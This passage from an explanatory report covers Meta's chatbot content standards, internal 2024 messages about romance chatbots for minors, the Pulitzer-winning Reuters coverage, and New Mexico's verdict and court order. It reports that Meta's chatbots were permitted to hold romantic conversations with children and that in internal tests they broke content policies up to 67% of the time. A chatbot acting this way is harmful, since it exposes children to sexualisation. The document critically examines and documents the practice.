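But PBS noted that the order protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new measures, and that Meta said it would appeal. The obligations last five years, though that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid declined to appoint a monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year.

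He also excluded WhatsApp from his orders, on the grounds that it does not recommend strangers or harmful content to adolescents. That makes sense for his main concern, adults finding children through Meta's recommendations, but less sense for chatbots. Meta AI is also in WhatsApp, and it can have a romantic conversation with a child without any recommendation system.

Later in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle child-safety claims by 51 other attorneys general. The deal, which still needed court approval, included a default daily time limit for teenagers, a block on night-time use and an independent auditor for five years. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called it historic but told Gioino (2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*) that he had hoped it would include his state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized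 AI chatbot interactions with minors". Because the deal has no such ban for the auditor to check, teenagers elsewhere in the United States would have to rely mainly on Meta's own rules, which the company can rewrite as it did in 2025.

### The Pulitzer Prize

Horwitz and his Reuters colleague Engen Tham won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for their work on Meta. The winning entry included the two chatbot stories and investigations of fraudulent advertising. In one of those investigations, Horwitz reported that Meta had internally projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". According to the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, they won for exposing Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation". The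 word "willingness" is hard to reconcile with Meta's position that the passages on children were an error.

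## Who approved the rules, and the evidence released in 2026

According to the Standards, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved them, as did its chief ethicist. This record and the accounts of unnamed employees were the main public evidence of how the rules came about until 26 January 2026, when internal messages from 2024 became public in the New Mexico case. The messages are directly relevant to Meta's claim that the passages on children were an error.

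### Approval, and pressure from above

In the August 2025 stories, which the Pulitzer Prizes republished, Reuters named none of the people who had approved the document and gave no date for the approval. The document ran to more than 200 pages, and the people who approved it may not have read every entry. A lawyer might have looked only at defamation and medical advice, and an engineer only at whether reviewers could apply the rules. The chief ethicist is harder to excuse, because someone checking the ethics of a chatbot's rules would presumably start with the pages on children. But Meta may have added those pages after approving an earlier version.

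Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's wish to get people to use the chatbots more. Two of them said that at meetings in 2024, Zuckerberg scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on these accounts.

Alison Lee, the former Meta researcher, explained why a company might want its chatbots to flirt. Social media companies sell more advertising when people spend longer on their apps, and she thought the best way to keep people there was to "prey on our deepest desires to be seen". Lee resigned shortly before Meta dissolved its Responsible AI division in late 2023, so her argument about the industry's incentives is not an eyewitness account of how Meta wrote the Standards.

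This evidence suggests that staff who wanted tighter rules had reason to expect to lose the argument, but none of it is an instruction to allow romance with children. A manager who heard that the chatbots were boring could have loosened the rules only for adults.

### How the messages became public

In December 2023, before Meta released its companion chatbots, New Mexico sued the company, alleging addictive design and a failure to protect children from predators. When the state later asked for records about chatbots, Meta objected that they were irrelevant and that producing them was "entirely infeasible" with the trial four months away. The state won that dispute at a hearing on 7 November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The messages became public eleven weeks after the hearing.

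Horwitz described the documents cited in the state's filing in a Reuters story, which DZRH News ran as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The state used the documents to argue that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents, so his views appear only as colleagues reported them.

### What staff wrote in 2024

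Coverage of the messages often merged three questions: whether a chatbot may have a sexually explicit conversation with a minor, whether an adult may create a romantic character who is meant to be under 18, and whether a chatbot may have a romantic conversation with a minor that stops short of sex. The Standards allowed the third. A person could answer no to the first two questions and yes to the third.

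In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create underage romantic characters. He did not believe such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

Both were writing about adults who wanted an underage partner, not about teenagers talking to a chatbot. But Davis thought romance with an imaginary minor sexualised minors, even though no real child was in the conversation. If she was right, romance with a real child presumably does too, which makes the Standards' distinction between "sensual" and "sexual" hard to defend.

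In February, an employee whose name is redacted said Zuckerberg wanted Meta to keep explicit conversations away from "at least younger teens". That phrase does not make clear what he wanted for 16- and 17-year-olds. The employee said Zuckerberg also opposed letting adults use underage characters for romance, as did Sinha and Davis.

The summary of a meeting on 20 February is less helpful to him. According to the summary, he wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship", be "less restrictive than proposed", and let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". This supports employees' claims to Reuters that he was impatient with safety limits. However, only the remark about racier conversation was specifically about adults. Without the proposal he was responding to, nobody can tell whether "less restrictive" also applied to teenagers.

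In the most damaging exchange, from March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The two employees also wrote that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

The first part is weak evidence about Zuckerberg, since managers in any large company may invoke the chief executive to end an argument. The second part is stronger, because the employees were describing work under way around them. It is also the only quoted message directly about romance for minors, which the employees described as a product Meta was building.

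Nick Clegg, who ran global policy at Meta until early 2025, also thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. In an email that Reuters quoted without a date, he worried that teenagers might use them mainly for sexual interactions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". Public policy staff, presumably from his department, were among those who approved the Standards, which allowed something close to what he had warned about. They may have approved them after he left.

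The headline about "sex-talking chatbots" is easy to misread. The curb that Zuckerberg reportedly blocked would have let parents turn the chatbots off. The quoted messages do not show him approving explicit conversations with children, and they show him opposing such conversations with younger teenagers.

### Meta's reply

Andy Stone accused the state's attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He told Reuters that even the selected documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted explicit chatbots kept from younger users and opposed letting adults create underage characters for romance. Sinha, Davis and Clegg did not respond to Reuters.

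The complaint about selection is fair, because a party to a lawsuit files what helps its case. But Meta has the rest of the correspondence and could publish whatever corrects the picture. Stone's reading of the February message is also fair, but he left out romantic conversation open to teenagers, the only one of the three that the Standards allowed. His defence also relies on an employee's second-hand account in February of what Zuckerberg wanted, so Meta can't easily dismiss the March account as hearsay.

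Meta responded separately to the point about parental controls, in a statement added to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. It said parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and it pointed to the controls it announced in October 2025 and its recent suspension of teenagers' access to the characters. None of this contradicts the claim that Zuckerberg rejected controls in 2024. Meta announced the October controls 19 months after the March 2024 exchange, and they still did not let parents switch off Meta AI.

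### Testing the claim of error

In August 2025, Stone called the passages inconsistent with Meta's policies. He implied that someone had added them without authority, rather than that the company had approved them and later regretted it.

Some of the evidence supports Zuckerberg. If the February message is accurate, he wanted limits on sexual content for at least some minors, so the policy Stone described was not something Meta invented after Reuters called. Meta's child-safety leaders were alert to romance involving minors and would surely have objected to the entry about the eight-year-old if they had seen it. The Wall Street Journal's report that Zuckerberg agreed in late 2024 to keep teenagers away from user-made characters suggests that he did not oppose every restriction.

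The evidence against Meta is stronger on the general rule. In March 2024 employees described romance chatbots for under-18s as work in progress. In spring 2025 Meta built a version of its assistant for teenagers that refused sexual conversations but still allowed romantic ones. That August, the Standards made the same distinction. The product plans, the finished product and the rulebook all agreed, which a stray annotation would not explain. It is more likely that Meta decided to let teenagers have romantic conversations with its chatbots and that the rule recorded the decision.

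The quoted messages concern teenagers or characters under 18, and none suggests that anyone in charge wanted a chatbot to admire an eight-year-old's body. A careless or badly supervised writer is a plausible explanation for the passages about younger children, though the approvers would still have failed to notice them or failed to object. Meta described all of the passages as one error, but that explanation is much more believable for those about younger children than for the others.

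No document made public so far shows who wrote the passages on children, or when. None of the messages Reuters quoted mentions the Standards, so the link between the 2024 plans and the 2025 text is an inference. If the drafts Senator Hawley demanded showed that the rule on romance first appeared in early 2024, alongside the work on romance chatbots, Meta's claim that it was an error would be very hard to defend. That claim would be much stronger if someone added the rule later and the approvers never saw it.

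### The verdict and the order in New Mexico

The trial did not answer that question. It had two phases, and chatbots played a minor part in both.

In the first phase, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness in the case, cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that Meta had not released the product it tested, and the 67% figure was the worst result, not the average. Testing is meant to find such failures before release, but the results also gave Meta evidence of how badly a chatbot's safeguards could fail.

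On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that exploited children's inexperience. *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) reported that the state's investigators had posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. Jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, or about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

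The penalty was for misleading young people about Facebook and Instagram as a whole. According to the instructions quoted in the judgment of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. McCoy's evidence may have influenced some jurors, but the verdict does not measure harm from chatbots or decide whether Meta's rules for them were lawful.

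Judge Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury in May, and on 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. States have traditionally used this legal claim against things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health, on top of the jury's penalty. Of that, $420 million is for treatment, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026). An expert for the state had proposed a 15-year plan, which Biedscheid cut to five years. He reduced the amount further because other social media companies shared responsibility.

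Biedscheid made one finding about chatbots, that the harm from Meta's products extended to people interacting with the chatbots "in a sexualized way". He relied on testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. This finding is the basis for the ban on romantic interactions with minors. Biedscheid described the problem as users misusing the chatbots, but a teenager who got a romantic reply that the Standards allowed was not misusing them. His passages on the chatbots cited neither the Standards nor the messages of 2024.

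Biedscheid refused to restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendation algorithms, partly because doing so might violate the First Amendment or Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He was bolder with chatbots, restricting what they may discuss with minors without raising either obstacle. This would make sense if a chatbot's words are the company's own product and not a user's post, as Evelyn Douek's distinction suggests, but he did not explain his reasoning. Even then, the First Amendment might still apply, because it can protect a company's own speech.

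Meta said it would appeal both the March verdict and the August order, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. News outlets had not reported that Meta had filed either appeal by early December 2026.
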